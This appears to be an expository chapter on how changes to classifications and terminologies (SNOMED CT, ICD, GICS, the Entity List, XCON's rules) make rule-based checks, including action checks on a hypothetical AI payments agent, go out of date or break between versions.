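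The US Food and Drug Administration approved varenicline in 2006 as an oral drug to help people stop smoking. A healthcare organisation had an alert for patients who smoked and were not receiving any drug to help them quit. To identify patients already receiving one, the software used a value set that staff had built from a list of generic ingredients, including varenicline. The value set included every product with a listed ingredient, whatever its route of administration.

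In 2021 the agency approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the organisation's drug database, it was automatically added to the value set. From then on, the software treated smokers who used the spray as already getting help to quit, so the alert didn't appear for them. The error was discovered only because one of the paper's authors happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked the organisation's value sets. The organisation then corrected the value set.

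Nobody had edited the rule or the list of ingredients. Nothing had drifted either by the definition that Fokkens and colleagues prefer, since "products that contain one of these ingredients" meant the same as before. But the staff had used the ingredient rule as a stand-in for "drugs that help people stop smoking", and the two no longer matched once the spray was on the market. This mistake is easy to make with the US drug terminology RxNorm, because it links drugs to their classes and uses by ingredient, which doesn't specify how a drug is administered.

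This is the only one of the nine faults that Wright and colleagues trace to a new product. The others look more like mistakes that were there from the start. At several organisations, for example, an alert that suggested beta-blockers for heart patients failed to appear for those who used timolol eye drops, a beta-blocker for glaucoma. So the series is weak evidence of how often drift causes faults, but useful evidence of what happens when a value set contains something it shouldn't.

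The effect depends on how the rule uses the value set. An extra drug silences the alert if the set exempts patients from it, as with varenicline and timolol, and produces needless alerts if the set triggers it. One alert told doctors to monitor drug levels in patients using cyclosporine eye drops, which barely enter the bloodstream, and a user replied "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Comments like this revealed three of the nine faults, and all three caused needless alerts. Doctors are unlikely to report a missing alert because they never see it. The same probably holds for the payments agent. If an extra company on the sanctions list blocks a legitimate payment, the supplier will ask about it, but nobody has a reason to ask about a payment that goes through because of an extra company on a list of pre-approved payees.

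Wright and colleagues advise builders to consider restricting a value set by route even when a drug has only one route, in case another appears. This would have prevented the varenicline fault. They also suggest an automatic report whenever a known drug arrives in a new form. But a blanket rule about routes can also cause problems. One organisation's software ignored duplicate drugs if their routes differed, so it gave no warning when a doctor prescribed an injected anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots) to a patient already taking one by mouth.

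### Why a high similarity score proves little

Suppose the smoking value set contained twelve products before the spray joined it. The overlap between the old and new versions is then

$$J = \frac{12}{13} \approx 0.92$$

The alert now fails for every smoker whose only product in the value set is the spray. If a hospital has 500 smokers who need the alert and this is true of 20 of them, the alert misses those 20. Yet the class's score makes it look stable, and someone who reviewed only classes that scored below 0.9 would skip it. With a hundred products in the original value set, the score would rise to 100/101, or 0.99, and the alert would still miss the same 20 patients.

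A low score can be just as misleading. If manufacturers replaced six of the twelve products with repackaged versions under new codes, the two versions of the value set would share six products out of eighteen, for a score of 0.33. As long as the new codes were in the value set, every patient would get the same alerts as before. The Jaccard index gives every member equal weight, but the effect of a change on a rule depends on how many cases have outcomes that depend on each member.

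Combining several scores into one adds problems of its own. Stavropoulos and colleagues applied SemaDrift to occupations in the Dutch censuses of 1869 and 1930. The most stable occupation, at 0.917, turned out to be the leftover category for jobs that fit nowhere else. Its extension scored a perfect 1, although the data contained only head counts, so the tool was comparing numbers of anonymous workers. Its label scored 0.75. The occupations had no formal definitions at all, and the overall figure comes out at 0.917 only if the missing intension also counts as a perfect 1:

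$$\frac{0.75 + 1 + 1}{3} \approx 0.917$$

SemaDrift's published formula also averages a class's similarity to every class in the next version, including all the unrelated ones:

$$\text{ext}_{1 \to 2}(C) = \frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2} J\big(\text{ext}_1(C), \text{ext}_2(C_i)\big)$$

where $n_2$ is the number of classes in that version. In an ontology of 100 classes with no members in common, a class that hadn't changed at all would score 1/100. This may explain an odd result in Capobianco and colleagues, who ran SemaDrift and their own tool, OntoDrift, on an ontology for cataloguing artworks. OntoDrift gave the 2011 and 2012 versions a similarity of 1.00, and SemaDrift gave them 0.24.

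In the comparison of the 2004 and 2006 versions, the tools' scores for the class "Equipment" differed in the other direction. SemaDrift scored it 1, meaning no change, while OntoDrift scored it 0.43. OntoDrift also compares the classes above and below a class, and the subclasses of "Equipment" had an overlap of only 0.22. A value set computed as "equipment and everything under it" could therefore have changed a great deal even though SemaDrift's score showed no change.

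### Listed and computed value sets

A written-out list would have kept the nasal spray out of the smoking value set, but lists can also have gaps. Chu, Kannan and colleagues (2019), in *SNOMED CT Concept Hierarchies for Computable Clinical Phenotypes*, give some idea of how large those gaps can be. For ten conditions, they compared the published code lists that US hospitals use to measure quality of care with rules that compute the codes from SNOMED CT's hierarchy. The rule for personality disorders, for instance, includes "personality disorder" and everything under it, except "organic personality disorder" and everything under that.

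| Condition | Codes in the rule | Codes the rule collects | Codes on the published list | Share of doctors' diagnosis terms the list captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 3 | 233 | 12 | 2% |
| Kidney transplant | 8 | 36 | 8 | 7% |
| Diabetes | 6 | 441 | 89 | 36% |
| Personality disorders | 2 | 48 | 26 | 55% |
| Bipolar disorder | 2 | 109 | 99 | 94% |
| Pain related to prostate cancer | 14 | 20 | 17 | 100% |

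The last column shows what percentage of the diagnosis terms caught by the rule the list would also catch, using the terms available to doctors in one hospital system. Across all ten conditions, the median list had 35% of the codes that the rule collected and 65% of the doctors' terms. The rules were also quicker to write, taking a median of 5 minutes, compared with 37 for a list with the same contents. However, Chu and colleagues timed only three of the lists and estimated the times for the rest with a formula fitted to their measured times for both rules and lists.

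These figures don't show how much of the gap came from lists going out of date. The study compared lists and rules at a single point in time, so it can't separate codes that SNOMED CT had added recently from codes that the lists' authors overlooked or left out on purpose. The size of the gap also depends on what the rules were meant to cover, and they all came from one medical centre. For pregnancy, the centre already had a broad rule that included complications and collected 1,262 codes, and it wrote a narrower one, with 156 codes, to match the published list. The list's 35 codes amount to 22% of the narrow rule's total and 3% of the broad one's.

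Still, the two kinds of value set fail under different changes:

| What changes | Listed value set | Computed value set |
|---|---|---|
| A new member appears that belongs | Misses it | Includes it |
| A new member appears that fits the computation but not its purpose | Leaves it out | Includes it wrongly |
| Editors move a class elsewhere in the hierarchy | Stays the same | May gain or lose members |
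| An authority extends a rule beyond the names on its list | Misses the new cases | Misses them until someone edits the computation |

Editors can also retire or replace a code, which can break either kind.

Chu and colleagues acknowledge that change can affect computed value sets. They think a rule will often still work when editors move a class, but that new releases may need a clinical review, especially if a rule includes only some of a class's subtypes. They leave open whether it is better to name the subtypes to include or the ones to exclude. A rule that names the subtypes to include presumably behaves like a list and misses new ones, while a rule that names exclusions lets in every new subtype, including any that don't belong.

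For an action check, whether to compute the value set or list its members probably depends on what membership does. If membership leads to a refusal, the dangerous error is a missing member, so computing the set makes sense. A list is safer when membership grants an exemption, because the dangerous error is then an extra member.

### When the publisher redraws the sectors

Investors sort companies into sectors using the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), which the index companies MSCI and S&P Dow Jones Indices publish together. In September 2018 the publishers broadened the telecommunication services sector and renamed it "communication services". Alphabet and Facebook moved into it from information technology, and Netflix and Disney from consumer discretionary. The sector kept its code, 50, so a rule that capped sector 50 to limit a fund's holdings in phone companies now also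 applied to search engines and film studios.

In March 2023 the publishers moved Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms from information technology to financials. This time the technology sector kept its name and code.

Suppose a fund may hold at most 25% of its assets in technology, and an action check compares each trade an AI agent proposes with this cap. The fund has 24% in technology, including 5 percentage points in payment firms, so the agent can buy 1 more point. When payment firms are reclassified out of technology, the fund's technology share falls to 19% without any trade, and the agent can buy 6 more points. If it keeps the payment firms, sells shares in other sectors and puts all 6 points into software companies, the check will allow it. The fund then has 25% in technology under the new classification and 30% under the one in force when the fund set its cap.

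The reclassification can also cause a breach. If the same fund had 22% in financials, also capped at 25%, that share would rise to 27%. A check that looks only at proposed trades wouldn't report the breach, though it should refuse the agent's next purchase of bank shares.

Whether the check should have refused the software purchases depends on what the cap was for. If the fund promised its investors to stay under 25% in the GICS technology sector, whatever that sector contains, the check is correct. If the managers wanted to limit losses from a fall in technology shares, the cap has become looser without anyone deciding that it should, since the payment firms' business didn't change when they were reclassified. A rule that contains only a sector code and a percentage doesn't record which purpose the managers had. The fund could keep its own list of technology companies, but its figures would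 then stop matching those of everyone who uses the official sectors.

### An export list whose reach changed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods. Until September 2025, a listing also covered an organisation's branches in the same country, even under another name. It didn't cover legally separate subsidiaries unless the Bureau listed them too. The Bureau was concerned that listed organisations could get around the restrictions by creating new companies.

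The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) changed this from 29 September 2025. The restrictions now extended to any foreign company $y$ for which

$$\sum_{x \in L} \text{share}(x, y) \geq 50\%$$

where $L$ contains the listed organisations and any company that the rule already covers through its owners. Exactly half is enough, so the rule reaches further than majority ownership. Two listed owners with 25% each are also enough. The ownership statement in the payments agent's model tests one owner at a time, so it would miss that case.

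The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change by adding sentences to the list's introductory text, and didn't need to add any names. A company that compared the names on the list before and after the rule could have found them identical (an overlap of 1), even though more foreign companies were now restricted. The Bureau warned that the government's Consolidated Screening List, which exporters search for restricted parties, would no longer be exhaustive. Exporters were strictly liable, so they could face penalties even if they didn't know who owned a customer. If an exporter knew that a listed organisation owned part of a customer but couldn't find out how much, it had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. In an action check, this would mean holding the shipment until the exporter had done one of these.

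Whether this counts as drift depends on which class the model uses. The rule did not change the label, definition or members of the class "organisation named on the Entity List", but it gave the class "organisation subject to Entity List restrictions" a new definition and many new members. Before the rule, the two classes differed mainly by some branches, so a modeller could use one in place of the other without much harm. The hospital's staff had similarly used an ingredient in place of a purpose.

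A value set copied from the published names would have missed every unlisted affiliate, and so would a computed one until someone added a statement about ownership. Companies that already applied the Treasury's similar 50% rule for sanctions could presumably adapt their ownership statement, and the Bureau expected their experience to make compliance easier. They would still have needed to know who owned whom, and the Bureau acknowledged that public ownership information is sometimes limited, especially for privately held companies.

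The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau suspended it on 10 November 2025, while a temporary licence for certain dealings with affiliates was still in effect. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the US and China, so the rule's return may depend on diplomacy.

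In December 2026, an unlisted affiliate is not under Entity List restrictions merely because a listed organisation owns half of it, so a model that still applies the affiliates rule will cause false refusals. After 10 January, a model without the rule will cause missed refusals unless the Bureau extends the suspension again or withdraws the rule.

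## How long a model stays wrong before it is revised

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the 10 January 2027 change in advance, so exporters can plan for it. Most changes come with less warning, and the model stays wrong until someone notices the change, writes a revision and deploys it.

The delay depends on three dates: when the world changed, when someone published the revision, and when the running system adopted it. Suppose Delmar, which is under sanctions, buys 60% of Harrow Shipping on 3 March. The firm that supplies ownership data publishes the change on 20 March, and the company with the payments agent loads the new data on 14 April. By then, the company's sanctions check has used a wrong record for 42 days. The supplier caused 17 days of the delay and the company caused 25, so instant publication would have shortened it by less than half.

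A revision can also be published before the change it describes. US authorities publish each year's new diagnosis codes in the summer, and the codes take effect on 1 October. A hospital that switched to them in August would have a model that was wrong until October. A published revision therefore needs to include the date it takes effect.

### Backdated revisions and what an audit needs

The data that the company loads on 14 April gives Delmar's ownership as starting on 3 March. This is a backdated revision, because it changes what the system holds about a past period. Suppose the agent paid Harrow on 28 March, and an auditor reviews the payment in June. The auditor needs to know who owned Harrow on 28 March to decide whether the payment broke the rule, and what the model contained that day to decide whether the check worked properly with the information it had.

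Database researchers call the period when a fact held in the world its "valid time", and the period when the database contained it its "transaction time". If the company keeps both, its records look like this:

| Harrow's majority owner | When this held in the world | When the system contained it |
|---|---|---|
| The founding family | From 2011, with no end date | Until 14 April |
| The founding family | From 2011 to 3 March | From 14 April |
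| Delmar | From 3 March, with no end date | From 14 April |

On 28 March, the system listed the founding family as Harrow's owner, so the check followed its rules when it allowed the payment. By June, the system had been updated to show that Delmar already owned Harrow on 28 March, which meant the payment should have been refused.

If the company had kept only the date of the sale, an auditor would probably conclude that the agent had paid a company the model already listed as sanctioned. If it had kept only the date it loaded the data, the payment would seem to come before Delmar's ownership, and nobody would have a reason to review it. With both dates, the company can list every payment to Harrow between 3 March and 14 April and rerun the check on each one.

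The company needs this history for its general statements as well as its facts. The check's result depended on an ownership record, a sanctions list and a threshold, so the auditor has to reconstruct all three as they stood on the day of the payment.

### XCON

Companies had trouble keeping rules up to date long before they had AI agents. In the 1980s they built expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. One of the best known was XCON, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

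DEC's customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders contained incompatible parts or left out necessary ones. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at DEC, Polit describes how technical editors used to check the orders by hand, creating a bottleneck that many attempts at automation had failed to remove. XCON corrected and completed each order, then worked out where the components should go in the cabinets. Part of its job resembled an action check, since it compared a proposed order with rules about what was allowed.

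XCON had about 750 rules when Carnegie Mellon University delivered it in 1980, and about 2,500 a few years later. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is around 60 rules a week.

DEC also had to find people who could make the changes. The engineers it first assigned to maintain XCON were mostly not AI specialists, and none of them knew the language XCON was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the work. When DEC added a second expert system to help its sales staff, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so DEC had to train more people. It eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Training a new maintainer therefore took about a year, during which half of XCON's rules would have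 changed. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

### Why XCON became harder to change

An XCON rule had a condition and an action, and the software carried out the action when an order met the condition. In such systems, several rules can match at once, and the software chooses among them by a general policy, such as preferring the rule with the most specific condition.

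Suppose one rule puts any disk drive in the first cabinet with free space, and another puts a particular large drive in a cabinet of its own. The second rule takes precedence for the large drive because it is more specific. If an editor adds a condition to the first rule, that rule may start to take precedence over the second, even though nobody has changed the second. The editor also can't tell from the second rule why it exists. It might prevent overheating, or it might only make a later step of the configuration easier.

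*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) identifies a major difficulty with large rule-based systems. Developers usually didn't specify what function a rule performed, so other people found the rule hard to understand and modify. A maintainer might have remembered the reasons for most of 750 rules, but DEC's product knowledge became too complex for any one person. DEC therefore divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in some of the products.

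DEC also developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it. The name stood for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit", R1 being Carnegie Mellon's name for the research version of XCON. Developers were meant to state the role each rule played in solving the problem, which XCON's rules had left readers to work out. Bachant (1988), in *RIME*, calls it a programming methodology that helps people design and develop an expert system, and a first step towards a tool that would automate some of the work. Bachant admits that DEC's understanding of XCON's task was incomplete for that purpose, even though XCON performed well and was in extensive daily use.

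Soloway and colleagues evaluated RIME's potential to make maintenance easier while DEC was still writing the new system. At that stage they could compare how the two versions were organised, but couldn't measure how much labour RIME would save over years of product changes, so their evaluation is weak evidence that a better language shortens the delay before a revision. They also describe XCON's performance as satisfactory while the system was getting harder to change. A company that tracked only the quality of XCON's output might not have noticed the problem until revisions began to arrive late.

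### When the maintainers don't set the timetable

Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describe PROSE, which configured telephone equipment for AT&T. Some of that equipment changed almost as fast as the DEC products XCON configured, for which they cite a figure of 40–50% a year. They say the maintainers' real problem was that they had no control over when the changes came. Product changes set their deadlines, however long the work took.

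Before PROSE, AT&T's official product information was in engineering drawings, which not everyone could read. Staff reworked it into paper ordering guides, spreadsheets and small configuration programs, which frequently became obsolete. Even if engineers published a change promptly, an account executive might still quote from last year's spreadsheet. PROSE shortened the delay after publication by having sales staff, engineers and customer service clerks use the same knowledge base.

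Even a single knowledge base goes out of date if nobody tells its maintainers about a change. At AT&T, some rules about which parts could go together followed from the physical equipment, but others were artificial limits that the marketing department had imposed, and no one could have worked those out by studying the hardware. Wright and colleagues there recommend that product designers tell maintainers about changes early. With enough notice, a revision can be ready on the day the product changes.

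A company learns quickly that its configurator is missing a new product, because sales staff can't order the product and will complain. The company also loses sales until it fixes the problem. When a payments agent pays a newly sanctioned company because its sanctions check is out of date, nobody complains in the same way.

### How much of a model is out of date between releases

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how the rate of change and the release schedule combine. Suppose each rule changes at random at an average rate of $r$ times a year, and a new release every $T$ years corrects all the rules at once. At time $t$ after a release, the chance that a given rule hasn't changed is $e^{-rt}$, so the expected share of rules out of date is $1 - e^{-rt}$. The average over the whole period between two releases is

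$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-rt}\right)dt \;=\; 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

For XCON, if half the rules change at least once in a year, then $1 - e^{-r} = 0.5$ and $r = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The table shows what this rate would mean under three hypothetical release schedules.

| Releases | Average share of rules out of date | Share just before a release | Chance that a decision resting on ten rules uses at least one that is out of date |
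|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 3% | 6% | 24% |
| Quarterly | 8% | 16% | 52% |
| Yearly | 28% | 50% | 86% |

The last column matters most for an action check, because a single verdict may depend on many statements. With quarterly releases, 92% of the rules are up to date on average, but about half of the decisions that rest on ten rules use at least one that is out of date. This figure comes from replacing $r$ with $10r$ in the formula. Calculating it as $1 - 0.918^{10}$ gives 57%, which is slightly too high because all ten rules were corrected in the same release and so tend to be current or out of date at the same time.

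The calculation makes several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot:

- It counts every edit to XCON as a change in DEC's products. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, points out that the written record of a field may never settle down even if the field itself is stable, and cites an expert system that always needed one more important addition. If only a quarter of the rules changed each year because of the products, the average would be 3.5% with quarterly releases and 13% with yearly ones.
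- It gives every rule the same rate of change. Suppose instead that half the rules never change and the others change four times a year on average. About half the rules would still change in any one year, but with quarterly releases 18% would be out of date on average, rather than 8%.
- It treats changes to different rules as independent. This doesn't affect the average share, but it does affect the last column. If a new disk drive changes eight related rules at once, the out-of-date rules are concentrated in fewer decisions, and the chance is lower.
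- It assumes that changes arrive without warning. A manufacturer that updates its configurator before it launches a product can have no delay at all.

An out-of-date rule doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the price threshold has risen from €10,000 to €12,000, the old rule still gives the right answer for a payment of €500.

The last big assumption is that the system adopts each release at once and that the release is fully up to date when it arrives. If a release describes the world as it was $d$ years before the system adopted it, the average share becomes

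$$1 - e^{-rd}\,\frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

At XCON's rate of change, if each release takes six months to install, an average of 35% of the rules are out of date with quarterly releases and 31% with monthly ones. Yearly releases installed without delay leave 28% out of date. A company that takes six months to install each release would therefore gain much more from installing releases faster than from getting them more often.

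### The codes for COVID-19

The World Health Organization maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which gives hospitals codes for recording diagnoses. As the early months of COVID-19 showed, a classification can change quickly in an emergency, but adopting the change can take much longer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The WHO learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan |
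| 31 January 2020 | The WHO creates the emergency code U07.1 for the new disease |
| 11 February 2020 | The WHO names the disease COVID-19 |
| 20 February 2020 | US guidance tells hospitals to use existing codes for the time being |
| 18 March 2020 | US authorities bring forward the start date of U07.1 from 1 October to 1 April |
| 1 April 2020 | US hospitals start to use U07.1 |

The WHO took a month to publish a code for COVID-19, and the United States adopted it two months later, rather than the eight months originally planned. The WHO could act quickly partly because it reserves a few codes in its disease classification for emergencies.

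The first of the three dates is uncertain here, because people were catching the virus before 31 December and nobody knows exactly when the first infection happened.

US authorities didn't backdate the new code, U07.1. Hospitals recorded COVID-19 patients in February and March under codes such as B97.29, which also covers several other coronaviruses. Anyone who searches US hospital records for U07.1 will therefore find almost no COVID-19 patients before April 2020, although the country confirmed its first case in January. Hospital software that kept patients with code U07.1 out of shared rooms would not have kept any COVID-19 patients out in March, because no patient could have had the code.

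### Ordinary release cycles in medicine

Except in emergencies, these revisions follow a schedule. New US diagnosis codes take effect each October, and since 2022 some have also taken effect in April. SNOMED CT's international edition came out twice a year until 2022, when its publisher moved to monthly releases. National editions, which add a country's own content, have their own schedules. The US edition has usually come out in March and September, so a hospital that relies on it can wait months for a change that is already in the international edition.

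The delay is much longer when a whole classification changes. The WHO's member states endorsed the tenth revision of the ICD in 1990, but US hospitals kept using an earlier edition for billing until 1 October 2015, 25 years later.

The publisher of the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, kept it current, but a popular tool that uses it fell behind. Researchers use the ontology to interpret experiments. If an experiment finds 200 genes that are unusually active in a tumour, a tool can test whether any of the ontology's classes, such as "DNA repair", contains more of those genes than chance would explain. The result depends on which genes biologists had linked to each class when the tool last copied the data.

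Until 2016, one of the most widely used of these tools, DAVID, ran on data from around the start of 2010, even though the Gene Ontology's curators kept publishing updates. *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis* (Wadi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) surveyed about 3,900 papers from 2015 that cited such tools and found that roughly two thirds had cited outdated software. In its tests, analyses using the old data found only about a quarter of the biological processes and pathways found using current data.

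That quarter is much larger than the share of old statements that had become false. Most of the change was presumably new knowledge about genes, so by the earlier definition the 2010 data were more incomplete than out of date. But the effect was the same for a researcher in 2015, who got a shorter list of results with no sign that any were missing.

### Industry codes from 1987

The US government created the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) in the 1930s to sort businesses by industry, and last revised it in 1987. In 1997 it introduced a replacement, the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), together with Canada and Mexico. The three countries revise NAICS every five years, most recently in 2022.

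The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, kept the SIC codes for its public database of company filings and uses them partly to decide which office reviews a company's documents. In 2025 the database still listed Netflix under "video tape rental" and Amazon under "catalog and mail-order houses". NAICS has had a class that names media streaming since its 2022 edition.

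This probably does little harm at the SEC, where an office can review Netflix's filings competently whatever the code is called. Harm is more likely when someone uses the codes for another purpose. Suppose a fund wants to limit its holdings in streaming companies, and its developers build the action check on SIC codes because the SEC publishes them for free. No SIC code stands for streaming, so a rule based on the video rental code would include Netflix but miss a competitor the SEC had classified under television or software.

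The SEC adopted no later edition, so here the third date never arrived. But a revision every five years isn't necessarily slow, because the share of a model that is out of date depends on $rT$, the expected number of changes to each statement between releases. If 2% of a model's classes change each year, a five-year cycle leaves about 5% of them out of date on average. A larger share of XCON's rules would have been out of date even with quarterly releases.

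### The case for releasing slowly

Some of this delay is deliberate. Each release creates work for its users, who have to test it, retrain staff and change the software that depends on it. When US hospitals were preparing for the tenth revision of the ICD, the authorities stopped most changes to the diagnosis and procedure codes from late 2011, with exceptions only for new diseases and technologies. This let hospitals prepare for the new revision without also having to adjust to many small changes.

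Testing matters more when a model's statements interact. XCON received sixty changes a week, and any of them could alter how another rule behaved. In an action check, an edit meant to fix a false refusal can cause a missed refusal elsewhere, and if the edit reaches the running system within an hour, nobody has time to catch the error first.

Releasing revisions slowly also keeps records comparable over time. The SEC's old codes let an analyst compare companies from 1990 with companies from 2020 under the same headings. The 2022 edition of NAICS ended the division between shops and online retailers, which makes sense now that most large retailers sell both ways. But anyone tracking the growth of online retail as a separate industry had to find another measure. The US Census Bureau publishes tables that match old codes with new ones, but these tables can't divide a class's past sales if nobody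 recorded them separately.

The costs on each side suggest how often to release. If $rT$ is small, the average share out of date is about $rT/2$. Let $c$ be the cost of testing and installing one release, and $k$ the yearly cost of errors if the whole model were out of date. The total yearly cost is then roughly

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{k\,r\,T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{k\,r}}$$

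At XCON's rate of change, and with invented figures of €5,000 per release and €1 million for $k$, the best interval between releases is about 44 days. If errors were a hundred times as costly, it would fall to about 4 days. The estimate assumes that testing a release costs the same however much has changed. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of changes, waiting saves nothing on testing.

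The formula also supports revising different parts of a model on different schedules. The payments company might review its classes and general statements only a few times a year, because they change slowly, and test each edit thoroughly, because it can affect distant parts of the model. A government can add a name to its sanctions list on any day, and the prohibition may apply at once, so the company would load new names daily or more often. An emergency route, like the one for U07.1, could handle a change to a general statement that can't wait for the next review. The drawback is that parts of the model updated at different times have to work together.

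## What goes wrong between versions

Suppose the company with the payments agent loads new sanctions every day but reviews its classes only twice a year. In May, the firm that supplies the sanctions data starts listing ships under a new class, "sanctioned vessel". The company's model won't include that class until the July review, so until then the loading software skips those ships. The supplier's list is correct, and the company's classes were fine when it last reviewed them, but the agent can now pay to charter a listed ship.

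A versioning failure occurs when two parts of a system use different releases of a model, or interpret a change between releases differently. Several parts of an action check depend on the model and can stop matching it, including the rules, the software that turns an invoice into codes, and the stored records. This can happen even when the world hasn't changed, because an editor who corrects an old mistake in the model can break a rule that relied on the mistake.

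### How a new release can break a rule

A rule that names a retired code usually keeps running. If the model replaces "sanctioned party" with "restricted party" under a new code, a payment check that collects everything under the old code gets an empty group. An empty group is valid, so the software raises no error and the check allows every payment. A hospital alert about the heart drug amiodarone stopped working in a similar way after the drug's code changed.

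A retired code does less harm in software that only compares individual codes than in software with rules that cover a class and everything under it, because those rules rely on the code's place in the hierarchy. In FHIR Chat's *best practice when SNOMED codes are retired* (2020), a developer asked whether a template with a fixed code could be locked to one release of SNOMED CT. Rob Hausam replied that the developers could probably leave the code alone until their next planned update, since it still existed and anyone was unlikely to rely on its place in the hierarchy.

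If a publisher reuses a code, the rule matches the wrong thing instead of nothing. SNOMED CT avoids this by keeping its retired codes permanently, but stock exchanges reuse ticker symbols. META belonged to an exchange-traded fund until January 2022, and Facebook's parent company began using it that June. Suppose a trading rule from 2021 capped holdings in any single company but exempted META because it was a fund. By July 2022, the rule would have exempted Facebook's parent company from the cap.

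Editors can also widen a class without changing its code. In January 2022, SNOMED CT's editors removed the causative agent from "infectious mononucleosis" so that the concept could group cases with different causes, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT January 2022 International Edition* (2022). They added a separate concept for cases caused by human herpesvirus 4 (the Epstein–Barr virus), which is presumably what the original concept meant. Records from 2021 and 2023 may therefore contain the same code with different meanings. Software can distinguish them only if it has information on which release each record used, and health records may not state that.

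When editors split a class, its old code has two successors, and software designed to handle only one may use the first. Suppose "bank transfer" is split into "domestic transfer" and "foreign transfer", and a rule requires a person to approve bank transfers above €10,000. If the conversion software replaces "bank transfer" in the rule with only "domestic transfer", large foreign transfers go through without approval. Merging classes can make a rule too broad. If "gift" and "sponsorship" become one class, a rule against gifts to officials also stops the company from sponsoring a city's marathon.

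A class can also move within the hierarchy while its code stays active. The January 2022 release of SNOMED CT removed "fear of X" concepts from under "phobia", because a phobia is an irrational fear and not every fear is irrational. A rule covering "phobia" and its descendants therefore no longer included them. The editors also retired "pressure ulcer", because two of its stages occur in intact skin. They renamed 33 of its descendants and moved them under a new concept, "pressure injury". A rule covering the descendants of "pressure ulcer" would match none of them in the new release, even though their codes had not changed.

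Such moves are common. One quality project in that release edited the relationships of 8,368 concepts, and the software-derived relationships changed for 15,487 concepts, about 4% of the terminology.

Finally, two components can use different releases. In July 2021, SNOMED CT's editors retired the attributes that recorded drug strength and introduced new ones with the same names but new codes. The new values were numbers stored in a separate file. Software built for the earlier format could load the new release and find no strengths, so a rule about high doses would have nothing to compare with its limit.

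### How SNOMED CT links a retired concept to its successors

When SNOMED CT's editors retire a concept, they record a reason and usually link the concept to one or more active ones. They also inactivate its relationships. The concept then has no parents or children, so a search for everything under its former parent misses it (NHS Digital, *SNOMED CT Fact Sheet Inactive Codes*, 2019).

The links differ in how much they guarantee. SNOMED International defines them in *Historical Association Reference Sets* and explains when to use each one in *Changes to Components*, which is based on the January 2026 editors' guide.

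| Link | When editors use it | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| SAME AS | The concept duplicated another | One |
| REPLACED BY | The concept was wrong, outdated or against policy, and has a close successor | One |
| POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO | The concept was ambiguous | Usually several, each a possible meaning |
| POSSIBLY REPLACED BY | The concept was outdated, for example because scientists now divide an organism into two | Two or more candidates |
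| PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO | The concept combined several ideas | Two or more, all needed together |
| ALTERNATIVE | The concept no longer belongs in SNOMED CT, such as a branded drug | Any number, such as the generic drug |
| No link | Nobody knows what the concept meant, or nothing suitable exists | None |

NHS Digital accepts that software may replace duplicates automatically in templates and protocols, but it wants a clinical review for concepts that were outdated, ambiguous or wrong. This seems sensible, because even a link to a single successor can change a rule's scope. For example, the January 2022 release retired "juvenile rheumatoid arthritis" as outdated and replaced it with "juvenile idiopathic arthritis". The newer diagnosis includes some forms of arthritis that the older one excluded, so a rule that follows the link covers more patients.

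Links to several successors need more care. If a retired concept "cough and fever" links to "cough" and "fever" as PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO, a converted record needs both codes. POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO means the record's original author may have intended any one of the successors, and software can't determine which. In an example from SNOMED International's *POSSIBLY_EQUIVALENT_TO*, converting an old code to "inhalational anthrax" would add a detail missing from the original code, that the patient had inhaled the bacteria.

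The replacement for a retired code can itself be retired. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.16 2024c* (2024), part of the standard for medical images, has a table of replacements for old SNOMED codes. One code for the spine used to map to a second code, which SNOMED CT's editors later retired as ambiguous, so the table now maps both to a third. Software that follows only one replacement can end up with another retired code.

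Sometimes a terminology retires a whole branch of concepts without replacing them. SNOMED International gave a year's notice that it would retire its concepts for numbers in January 2023, with some exceptions. Its *Inactivation of the Navigational Concept hierarchy* (2024) announced another such removal 15 months ahead and stated that no action was required. But anyone whose rule named one of those concepts would need to revise it.

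Queries need to use the links as well. SNOMED CT's query language normally returns only active concepts, while health records keep the codes doctors originally entered. In an example from SNOMED International's *History Supplements*, a search for referrals missed 738,090 patient records because they contained a retired code for radiology referrals. A query can also include retired concepts that are linked to its results, using one of three standard profiles. The strictest, which SNOMED International suggests for clinical decision support, uses SAME AS and a link for concepts that moved between editions. It leaves out REPLACED BY, which avoids doubtful matches but misses records that can only be found through that link.

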